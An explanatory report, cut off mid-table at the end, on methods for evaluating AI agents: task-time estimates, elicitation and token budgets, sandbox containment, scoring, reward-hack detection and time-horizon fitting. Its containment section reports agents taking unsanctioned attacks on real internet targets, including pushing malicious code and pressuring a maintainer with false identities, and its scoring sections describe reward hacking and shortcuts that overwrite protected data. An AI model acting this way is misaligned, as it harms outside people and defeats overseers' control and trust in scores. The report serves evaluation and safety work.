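The difficulty scale has no natural unit, so Liu and colleagues convert it to hours using METR's 2025 tasks, which have human completion times. They fit a straight line between each task's difficulty and the logarithm of its human time. The line explains 81% of the variation, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by about 2.26. If one task takes a person an hour, a task two units harder should take about 5 hours. For a new task, an evaluator runs a range of models on it, estimates its difficulty from their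 passes and failures, and uses the line to predict the human time.

Liu and colleagues checked the predictions against Cybench, a set of security competition puzzles with recorded times for the first human solution. Predictions for 92.3% of the tasks fell between half and double the recorded time. The correlation was weaker than that figure suggests, with an *R*² of 0.45, although no other method they tried did better. Two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, estimated the times from the task descriptions and put the puzzles in roughly the right order, but their estimates were consistently too long. On SWE-bench Verified, BRIDGE's predictions were again closer than the language models' to the human estimates, which came only in broad bands such as 15 minutes to an hour.

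An error of a factor of two would often be acceptable for a long task, because estimates made by hand can be very inaccurate. But first-solve time is a slightly odd target, since it is the fastest entrant's time in a competition, while METR's task lengths are averages over everyone who succeeded.

A more serious problem is circularity. The hours in BRIDGE's result come from METR's contractors, but Liu and colleagues present its finding that horizons double about every six months as an independent reproduction of METR's trend. If those contractors were twice as fast as typical professionals, every BRIDGE prediction would be half as long as it should be. Part of the theoretical case for the straight line also comes from METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially. The passes and failures on other benchmarks are new evidence that a common scale of difficulty fits several kinds of task, but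 they can't confirm that METR timed people correctly.

Estimating human times from models' results also weakens the reason for measuring human time. Suppose developers train their models heavily on one kind of day-long job until nearly all of them can do it. BRIDGE would rate the job as easy and predict that people finish it quickly, even though they would still need a day. An evaluator who relied on that prediction would miss an increase in the length of jobs that agents can do.

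The straight line is also doubtful in places, because Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between about 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, two tasks of nearly equal difficulty can differ 15-fold in how long they take a person, so difficulty is little help in predicting which takes longer.

The method has less data to work with for the hardest tasks. Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench tasks that no model had solved, because when every model fails a task, the results don't show whether it is slightly too hard for them or far beyond them. Evaluators building a suite for future models need many such tasks, and they still have to pay someone to do them or accept an estimate.

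## Running the agent with enough tools, budget and containment

An agent's score depends on the model, the scaffold, the instructions, the budget and whether the test machines work. Elicitation means setting up everything except the model so that the model can show its full ability. Poor elicitation makes the score too low, and the evaluator can't tell this from the score alone.

### From first access to a thousand runs

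METR starts by setting up access to the model and studying how it behaves. For an unreleased model, this includes controlling who can use it and debugging an unfamiliar interface. The staff then use a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold. This may be a general-purpose loop such as ReAct, in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result, or a developer's own coding product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. They also fix failures caused by the setup rather than the model, such as an agent writing commands in a format the scaffold doesn't recognise.

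Evaluators then run the agent on a separate, larger test set, with six independent attempts at each task, or about 1,000 runs in all. With restarts and checks, this takes at least one to two weeks. They repeat each task because an agent often passes on one attempt and fails on the next. Even with six attempts, if the agent's true success rate on a task is 50%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 20 percentage points, so most of the precision has to come from having many tasks.

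The two sets are separate because choosing the scaffold that does best on the test tasks would inflate the agent's score. Suppose five scaffolds are equally good, and the agent passes half of all tasks with any of them. If the evaluator tries each scaffold once on the same 20 tasks, the scores will differ by chance, and the best of the five will average about 63%. Reporting that score would overstate the agent's success rate by about 13 points. Testing the chosen scaffold on a fresh set of tasks removes this error. Repairs can cause a similar problem, because someone who has just watched the agent fail a task may add an instruction that helps with that task and few others. Earlier models didn't have that help.

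A small development set can miss problems that arise only in long runs, such as a scaffold that loses track of earlier work. Once the test has begun, a reasonable rule is to repair faults that would hurt any model's performance, such as a crashed server, and rerun the affected attempts, but not to change the instructions or scaffold.

### What a failed attempt can mean

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a typical setup for security tasks. The agent worked in an isolated Linux system with five tools: Python, a command line, two reverse-engineering programs, and a tool for submitting the answer. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right answer, the record of the attempt outgrew the model's context window, or the agent had used 2.5 million tokens. The last two endings count as failures, but neither shows that the task was too hard, because the agent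 may have been repeating the same steps or one step from the answer.

Evaluators need to know why each attempt ended. If several models get the same error from the same tool, the tool is probably the cause, and running a known solution in the same environment can confirm this. Time limits can also end an attempt that might have succeeded. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers allowed 90 minutes for each call to a model and reran every attempt that hit this limit. When the context window filled up, they used compaction, which replaces earlier turns with a summary that the model writes.

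The direct way to test whether the budget was too small is to raise it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an example from May 2026. Six tasks in the institute's suite of narrow security problems take experts eight hours or more. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed five of them every time. Without the cap, it passed the sixth on every attempt too. A reader who saw only the capped result would have thought the sixth task was beyond the model.

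If the agent still fails with working tools and plenty of tokens, the evidence for a real limit is stronger but not conclusive. McFadyen and colleagues warn that even a flat curve describes the model under their protocol, and that another scaffold or another way of dividing the tokens might do better. A success without reward hacking shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that it didn't do it in this setup. Anyone who argues that a model is safe because it can't do something relies on failures, so they need the most careful elicitation.

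### How far a token budget goes

The model uses most of its token budget reading the record of the attempt so far, which it does before each action. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the model reads about 1,000 tokens on the first turn and 100,000 on the hundredth, for a total of about 5 million over the 100 turns. At that rate, a budget of 2.5 million tokens runs out after about 70 turns.

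McFadyen and colleagues measured how much larger budgets help. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Every model had the same simple scaffold and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one condition the agent learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other it learned only that its answer had been saved. Each task got five attempts per condition. The researchers plotted the share of attempts that had produced a correct answer against the number of tokens used.

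| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
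| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget, so that the benchmarks are easier to compare. TerminalBench's gain of 1.3 points is more significant than it looks, because the budget rose by barely a third and all six models were still improving when the tokens ran out. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro had flattened. Scores on HealthBench had also flattened within its usual budget, although that budget was tiny.

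The gains also varied widely between models. On FrontierMath, the average gain was 11.7 points with a spread of 11.0, and that test had only 12 problems.

McFadyen and colleagues scored attempts somewhat generously. An attempt got full credit if any of its submissions was correct, so the curves could never fall. In practice, someone who doesn't know the answer has to pick one submission. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission from the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. Telling the agent whether it was right also helped it on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Such feedback is realistic for a hacker, who can see whether an attack has worked, but less so for a doctor or a scientist.

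The evidence for security tasks is stronger. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. Agents solved around 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues included for this suite were still improving at 50 million tokens.

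### Why the budget changes the horizon

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, compared the fewest tokens any agent needed for each task with the time a skilled person needs. It covered 78 of the institute's security tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Token use rose roughly in proportion to human time, or a little more slowly. The institute's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those round figures rise faster than its fitted curve, so they're only a rough guide.

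A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, while short tasks still get a full attempt. This lowers the agent's success rate on long tasks, so the curve fitted to success rate falls to 50% or 80% at too short a task length. The Last Ones, one of the institute's simulated company networks, would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

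The institute estimated horizons at an 80% success rate on its narrow security tasks, using budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. With the larger budget, the horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours for one recent model, and from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the strongest models.

The 14-hour figure is somewhat uncertain. In May the longest task in the suite took 12 hours, so unless the institute had since added longer ones, 14 hours is longer than any task it tested. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and few of those had human baselines. The direction of the change is much more certain than its size, because the smaller budget made agents fail tasks they could otherwise finish.

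Newer models generally gain more from a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that later models solved more tasks on every benchmark they compared, and solved them more consistently on all but HealthBench. Token savings were less consistent. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early as the budget grew, while later ones generally kept improving. However, the institute reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

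A low token cap can therefore hide part of the improvement between model generations. For models released over the past year, the institute's trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At that ratio, a doubling time of four months at the lower budget would be two and a half months at the higher one.

A low cap can still be useful for comparing results over time, which is why AISI kept its cap of 2.5 million tokens and its simple scaffold in May. Without the cap, the best models passed so many tasks that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. AISI acknowledged that the cap understated what models could do. The cap seems sensible for tracking a trend, but poor for deciding how dangerous a model could be. A horizon measured under it would also be a poor guide to safety for a decision-maker who didn't know the budget, because two hours and 14 hours can both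 be honest results for today's best models and suggest very different precautions.

### Choosing a budget

Large token budgets can be inexpensive. At the institute's limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in its narrow security suite would cost about $3,600 at the average price, far less than human baselines for long tasks. Very long tasks are more expensive for agents too. On MirrorCode, where agents rebuild whole programs, one model used up to a billion tokens. At $60 per 50 million tokens, a billion would cost $1,200 per attempt.

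Irregular proposed choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Cost per success is high when the budget is so small that almost no attempts succeed, and also when it is so large that agents continue long after they have made a fatal mistake, so the cheapest budget lies somewhere in between.

This is a good rule for someone buying work, but it can mislead a safety evaluator. Suppose an agent succeeds on 5% of attempts with 5 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget adds 10 points. If every attempt uses its full budget, the figures are:

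| Budget per attempt | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 5% | 100 million |
| 10 million | 15% | about 67 million |
| 20 million | 25% | 80 million |
| 40 million | 35% | about 114 million |

The cost per success is lowest at 10 million tokens, but the agent succeeds more than twice as often at 40 million, and an attacker with money would pay for the larger budget. The institute has since begun work on "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether increasing the budget still lets a model complete harder tasks. This suits a safety evaluation better than choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success. Results at low budgets are still useful because they indicate what people with little money could do, and falling prices will let those people afford higher budgets.

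An evaluator can use a budget of 50 million tokens on one long attempt or split it into ten attempts of 5 million each. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget worked best for questions that needed no tools. It worked least well for tasks in which the agent changes files or systems as it goes, because each new attempt has to start over.

At the other extreme, a 2026 study had models answer without any written reasoning and estimated GPT-5.5's horizon at about three minutes, with a very wide interval. The same model passed nearly all of AISI's longest security tasks, but the tasks were different and the two results don't isolate the effect of reasoning. The three-minute figure matters most to people who want to supervise models by reading their reasoning, because it roughly measures how much a model can do without writing any. It's too imprecise for fine comparisons. If the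 study's tasks resemble METR's, part of the imprecision may come from the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where a small difference in ability can change the horizon a lot.

### Containing the agent

Thorough elicitation also makes a test more dangerous. To find out the most an agent could do in a cyberattack, evaluators give it powerful tools and a large budget, and may run it without the developer's safety filters. They must then make sure it attacks only the systems they built for the test.

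In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations, during a security challenge. The institute had run the challenge 122 times with seven models, and the actions occurred in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

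The behaviour began on 25 July, and the security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system on 28 July. Staff then stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not broken out of the sandbox, the isolated system they worked in. Nobody had told them not to use that access against outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The mistake is still a reason to check that every task has a legitimate solution, which an evaluator should do anyway to make the score valid.

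Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, which the institute tested in 43 runs. That is about one in five, but it doesn't predict how often the model would behave this way elsewhere, because the conditions were unusual and the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and other material that later agents found and used. This also makes the measurement less reliable, because six attempts at a task are independent only if an agent can't receive help from an earlier attempt.

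In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular explains that some of its test environments unintentionally had internet access, and that some models took offensive actions against real systems.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October, resumed most of its evaluation work that week. It had made three changes:

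- It tightened control of internet access, which staff must now justify for each test instead of allowing by default.
- It introduced monitoring that watches evaluations as they run and can flag or block actions outside the task. The July alert had come from general security monitoring, after the fact.
- It reassessed how it designs tests and their environments, on the assumption that a capable agent may try to go beyond its task.

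AISI (2026) wrote in its follow-up of 23 October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, likewise warns against relying only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends giving agents few permissions, using credentials that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. These precautions are likely to matter more with newer models. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

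Containment can also lower a score. An agent that can't download a program it needs may fail a task it could otherwise finish, and the failure will look like a lack of ability. Evaluators can avoid much of this by installing the necessary tools in advance and testing the restrictions on the development set. Still, a result from a restricted network isn't strictly comparable with one from the open internet, so evaluators should report the agent's network access along with its token budget.

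## Scoring long work

When a run ends, the evaluator has the agent's output and a record of the steps it took. Scoring is easy if the output is a program that either works or doesn't, and much harder if it is a research report. Evaluators have four main methods: testing the final result automatically, giving partial credit at checkpoints, measuring quality on a continuous scale and comparing it with people's results, and asking experts to judge the work.

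### Automatic tests

An automatic test of the final result costs almost nothing to run and produces the passes and failures evaluators need to calculate a time horizon, but a good test is expensive to write. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes the work behind a benchmark of 108 tasks on ordinary desktop software and websites. For each task, a coding agent drafted tests from the scoring rules. Two people then did the whole task to check that the instructions made sense and the scorer rewarded the right outcome. Finally, several leading agents attempted it, because they may find solutions that the designer didn't think of.

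The team looked for tests that failed good work or passed bad work. A test may reject good work over a harmless formatting difference. If a task asks for the shortest walking route but the test checks only the places along the way, an agent can pass with a driving route.

A test also misses any damage it doesn't check for. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent uploaded a code project as asked but included a secret key that should have stayed private. OSWorld 2.0 has separate checks for side effects like this, but only for some tasks.

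### Partial credit in OSWorld 2.0

One OSWorld 2.0 task is to submit an expense claim. The agent has to follow a written guide, match receipts to bank charges, and copy the employee's details from an earlier report. While it works, an email arrives that changes what the claim should contain. Claude Opus 4.7 kept track of most of the evidence but submitted the form with some wrong allowances and attachments. A pass-or-fail test scores that attempt zero, the same as if the agent had never opened the form.

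XLANG Lab and collaborators check the computer's final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. They report the share of tasks the agent fully completed and the average partial credit. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

| Agent | Fully completed | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | about $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | about $34 |
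| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | about $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | about $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | about $2 |

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the first three agents could take several actions per step and the last two could take only one. Running Opus 4.8 once on all 108 tasks cost about $7,800.

The choice of score changes which model looks better. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 on partial credit but clearly behind it on finished tasks. Finished tasks matter most to someone who wants to hand over work, since a claim for the wrong amount may be worse than no claim. Partial credit is more useful when nearly every agent fails, because it can still show which ones are getting closer.

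Partial credit and the completion rate can differ widely even for a very good agent. If an agent passes each of 27 checkpoints 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task only 25% of the time. At 98% per checkpoint it completes the task 58% of the time, so a small rise in partial credit can come with a large rise in completions. But real checkpoints are far from independent. An agent that independently passed each one half the time would almost never complete a task, whereas GPT-5.5 earns about half the credit and completes 13% of tasks. It must be doing very well on some tasks and badly on others.

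Completion rates fell steeply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of those taking 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task. The 108 tasks are split into several groups, so one or two tasks can change a group's rate a lot, but the decline is too large for that alone to explain.

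XLANG Lab and collaborators write that partial scores stayed high on the longest tasks, but they also report that on 76% of the tasks that take people more than two hours, the average partial score across five models was below 30%. These statements could both be true, since some of the five models were much weaker than GPT-5.5. Still, many of the failed attempts probably did not come close to completing the task.

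Newer models score higher, but it isn't clear on which measure. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reported in August that Simular's agent Sai had reached 73%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.57%. Cross calls the 73% a success rate. If it counts only full completions, the best result more than tripled in about two months, but if it is a partial score, the best result rose from 54.8%, a much smaller change. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure is probably a partial score or an average over several attempts, because no whole number of tasks out of 108 or fewer comes to 62.57%. If Sai's score is the same kind of figure, it doesn't show that agents now finish 73% of these tasks.

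Checkpoints take more work to write than a single test, and the designer has to decide how much each is worth. An agent can also earn partial credit by completing only the easy checkpoints and then submitting. Training models on partial scores would reward this behavior.

### Continuous scores and human results

Some jobs, such as making a program run faster, have no natural end, so the evaluator scores whatever the agent has achieved when time is up. Turning that score into a pass or a fail, as METR did in its 2025 paper, hides how far the agent scored above or below the pass mark.

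Evaluators can keep more of this information by converting the score into the time people need to reach it. Suppose a program takes 60 minutes to run, and skilled people cut that to 40 minutes after two hours of work and to 30 minutes after eight. An agent that cuts it to 30 minutes has done what takes people eight hours. If another agent cuts it to 25 minutes, the evaluator can say only that this would take people more than eight hours.

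METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that used a similar conversion to compare two models as assistants. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further). METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Everyone had an AI model, so the result doesn't show how much either model helps compared with having none.

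The most demanding part of this method is the human work needed for the comparison. Its main weakness is that an agent can improve the number by making something else worse. For example, it can make a training script faster by training the model less, unless the evaluator also requires the trained model to reach a certain quality. The NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, has such a requirement.

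METR uses a version of that competition with a limited budget. This was the main test METR (2026) used to conclude that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The conclusion also drew on information from Anthropic, the model's developer, which had the opportunity to edit the summary before METR approved it. One optimisation task is a narrow basis for a claim about checkable work in general, so the conclusion depends a good deal on what Anthropic told METR.

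### Finding and counting reward hacks

Reward hacking can raise any of these scores without the agent doing the intended work. METR searches for suspicious runs, and human reviewers decide whether to change the scores of the runs it flags. METR then calculates the results.

Automatic flagging greatly reduces the number of runs reviewers need to read. Suppose 30 of 1,000 runs contain a hack, and the system flags 90% of those and 2% of the other runs. Reviewers then read about 46 runs, 27 of which contain a hack. The other three hacked runs still count as passes, and reviewers who read only flagged runs will miss them. Reading a random sample of 100 unflagged runs as well gives reviewers only about a 28% chance of seeing at least one of the three.

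A model's written reasoning can make hacks easier to spot. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. Evaluators can review the reasoning only if the developer lets them see it, and the method works less well if the model can cheat without writing anything revealing.

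Reviewers also have to decide which shortcuts count as hacks. In 216 OSWorld 2.0 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agents extracted hidden application data in about 14% of tasks and bypassed the visible interface in about 33%. Some shortcuts are efficient ways to do the task, and on one task agents could succeed either through the interface or by editing the underlying data. But GPT-5.5 edited a purchasing spreadsheet's file directly and overwrote a protected row when it should have added new purchases below. Whether a shortcut is acceptable depends on what the user wanted, and the user may not have stated that in the instructions.

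How the evaluator counts hacked runs can matter as much as how many there are. In this invented example, hacks become more common as tasks get longer:

| Task length | Honest passes | Hacked passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 65% | 5% | 70% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 10% | 60% |
| 8 hours | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 20% | 40% |

The agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, depends on how hacks are scored, even though the agent's behavior is the same. It is 4 hours if hacks count as failures, 8 hours if they count as passes, and a little over 5 hours if the hacked runs are left out.

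Counting hacks as failures is the best default, because the agent hasn't shown that it can do the work. But this may understate its ability, since an agent that finds a shortcut has no reason to try the intended route. The evaluator can fix the loophole and run the task again, which tests that ability directly but takes time. When there is no time for that, the evaluator should publish two scores, one counting hacks as failures and one counting them as successes. For a safety decision, the number of hacks is also worth reporting separately, because an agent that often cheats on tests may also cut corners in real work.

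### Judging the work as a whole

Work can pass every fair test and still be unusable. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole rather than relying on automatic tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's research, reports that maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench. They objected to the quality of the code and to changes that broke a project's conventions. Maintainers also reject changes written by people, so this figure doesn't measure how much worse agents are than programmers, but it does show that passing the tests is a much lower bar than being ready to use.

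Expert judgment can also reveal weaknesses that harder tests miss. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. An automatic test usually can't detect this kind of mistake, because the test's designer has already chosen the measure of success. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) likewise found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on tasks from the organisation's own work.

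METR has since used such tasks more. In its September summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) describes testing the model on Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and on Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a test of conceptual reasoning.

In results that Kinniment and colleagues published in November, METR's staff scored AI evaluations that models had designed and, according to Newsroom America, found none of them useful. In another of the November tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. That result is easier to interpret because it includes a direct human comparison. Researchers might also reject many evaluations designed by people, so a good comparison would mix some in and hide who wrote each design.

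Models may be improving at this work despite the result of zero useful designs, because designs can get much better before any of them is good enough to use. A graded score would show that improvement, while the count of useful designs shows whether METR could give the job to a model today, which is the more practical question.

Expert judgment is the most expensive scoring method to repeat. If an agent makes six attempts at each of 20 tasks and two experts each spend three hours on every result, scoring takes 720 hours and costs $144,000 to $252,000 at the rates METR offered for human baselines. The evaluator would pay that again for the next model, whereas an automatic test would cost almost nothing to reuse.

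Experts can also disagree, and polished writing can mislead them. In a research task that AISI examined, an agent's paper cited 46 works. Searches of three registries confirmed 20, found matching titles for another 8, and left 18 unconfirmed. For a paper by human researchers on the same problem, only 4 of 69 references were unconfirmed. The works the agent cited may still exist even if the registries don't list them, but a judge who reads only the paper might never check.

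### Reading a record of 13 million tokens

To learn how the agent produced that paper, someone has to read the record of the run, which contains almost 13 million tokens. At about three words for every four tokens, that is nearly 10 million words. At 250 words a minute, reading it once would take about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks. The reader would also need to know the field and connect events that may be thousands of pages apart.

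Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) present AISI's tool for this problem in *Transect* and try it on a run in which an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 had to devise a way to detect when changes in data make a certain kind of model less accurate, test the method and write a paper. A main agent handed out work to other agents 79 times, and those agents produced 89% of the tokens. A human operator sent 57 messages to help with practical problems.

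Transect puts the whole run on one timeline. It extracts facts from the record, such as when the operator wrote or how many tokens each step used, and uses a language model to label what the agent was doing, with categories the evaluator defined in advance. Each label links to the original text, so a reviewer can start with the overall pattern and read only the parts that look important.

The timeline of this run began with a long stretch of setting up tools and permissions. Later, reviewing and writing the paper took about three-quarters of the new tokens, while thinking up solutions took only about 22,000. The labelling model classed two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming hypotheses. A reader of the final paper alone would not have seen how little of the effort went into new ideas.

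That conclusion depends on the labels, though. Each output could have only one main label, so the count misses any hypothesis the agent formed while doing something else. For this reason, Pilditch and colleagues treat the missing labels as weak evidence. The setup may also have pushed the agent towards practical work, and a single run isn't enough to separate that effect from the model's own tendencies.

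The labelling model classified every output five times, and all five labels agreed for about 82% of them. This shows how consistent the labels are, but consistent labels can still be wrong, because a model that misunderstands a category can make the same mistake five times. The labeller was Claude Opus 4.7, the same model that had done the research, so it may miss problems that the agent also missed, such as a weak argument.

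Evaluators also make many choices, such as which model to use, how to define the categories and how much text to show at once. Someone who tries several combinations may report only the one that gives the most interesting result. Transect keeps the settings and the individual answers so that others can check them, but this doesn't make the labels correct. Experts would have to label a sample of the same outputs, without seeing the model's answers, to measure how often the labels are right. Labeling a few hundred outputs would take far less time than reading the whole run, and the evaluator could use the measured error rate when judging later runs of the same kind.

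## Turning passes and failures into a time horizon

Scoring leaves the evaluator with a list of attempts, each with a pass or a fail and the time the task takes a skilled person. To get a time horizon from this list, Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to each agent's results:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon and *β* is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. Every doubling of task length divides the odds of success by e^*β*. With a slope of 0.57, the predicted success rate is 36% at twice the horizon and 24% at four times the horizon.

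The formula has the same form as the one in BRIDGE, which estimates each task's difficulty from models' results. Instead, Kwa and colleagues use the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. They therefore assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount.

### Fitting the curve

The fitting software looks for the values of *h* and *β* that make the recorded results most probable. It does this by maximising a sum over all the tasks:

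Σ *w* (*S* ln *p* + (1 − *S*) ln(1 − *p*))

*S* is the share of attempts at a task that the agent passed, *p* is the success rate the curve predicts for that task, and *w* is the task's weight, which is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. The square root is a compromise, because giving every family equal weight would treat 20 variants of a task as no more informative than one.

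The logarithms heavily penalize confident mistakes. If the agent fails a task where the curve predicts a 50% success rate, the failure contributes ln(0.5), or −0.7, to the sum. If the curve predicts 99.9%, the failure contributes ln(0.001), or −6.9. A failure on a trivially easy task counts about ten times as much as a failure near the horizon. The software can reduce that penalty by fitting a flatter curve, but a flatter curve also predicts more success on very long tasks.

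Because of this, an agent with a better record can get a lower headline figure, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows with Claude Opus 4.6. When METR changed the data so that the agent passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Without the few failures on easy tasks, the software fitted a steeper curve.

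The statistical mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 also involved the slope. The software subtracted a penalty that grew with *β*², which made every curve slightly too flat. This raised the 50% horizon for strong agents and lowered the 80% horizon for nearly all agents.

### The uncertainty interval

METR uses a bootstrap to estimate how much the horizon would change with a different set of tasks. The bootstrap simulates a new suite by drawing at random from the existing one. It draws as many task families as the suite contains, putting each one back after drawing it, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, then recalculates the weights and fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the confidence interval.

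Drawing whole families matters because variants of a task tend to be easy or hard together. Drawing tasks one by one would treat them as independent evidence and make the interval too narrow.

For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In METR's note on the limits of the measure, Kwa said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Such intervals are wide partly because there are too few tasks of the right length. The best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, but *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range.

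A few tasks can change the estimate a lot. About 15% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 are public, and when METR left them out, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped by about 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the change came from machine-learning research problems in RE-Bench. On four of these, Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of its attempts, while Opus 4.5 had passed between none and half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

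Comparisons between agents are somewhat more precise than individual horizons. An unusually hard set of tasks lowers every agent's horizon, so part of the error cancels when an evaluator compares two agents. The interval around a horizon doesn't account for possible errors in the human times or in the shape of the curve.

### A worked example with two curves

GPT-5's figures from 2025 are enough to reconstruct its whole curve. Its 50% horizon was 137 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the slope has to satisfy

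*β* (log₂ 137 − log₂ 25) = ln 4

The two logarithms differ by 2.45, because 25 minutes is 2.45 doublings short of 137. Dividing ln 4 (1.39) by this difference gives a *β* of about 0.57. An eight-hour task is 1.81 doublings longer than the horizon, so the formula gives a 26% chance of success. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, which requires a task about eight doublings shorter than the horizon, or about half a minute long.

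A simpler curve gives quite different answers. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time that a task contains. The success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

*P*(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. The arithmetic is the same as for independent steps, with minutes of human work in place of steps. Ord used it to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply repeat that to finish two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

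| | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
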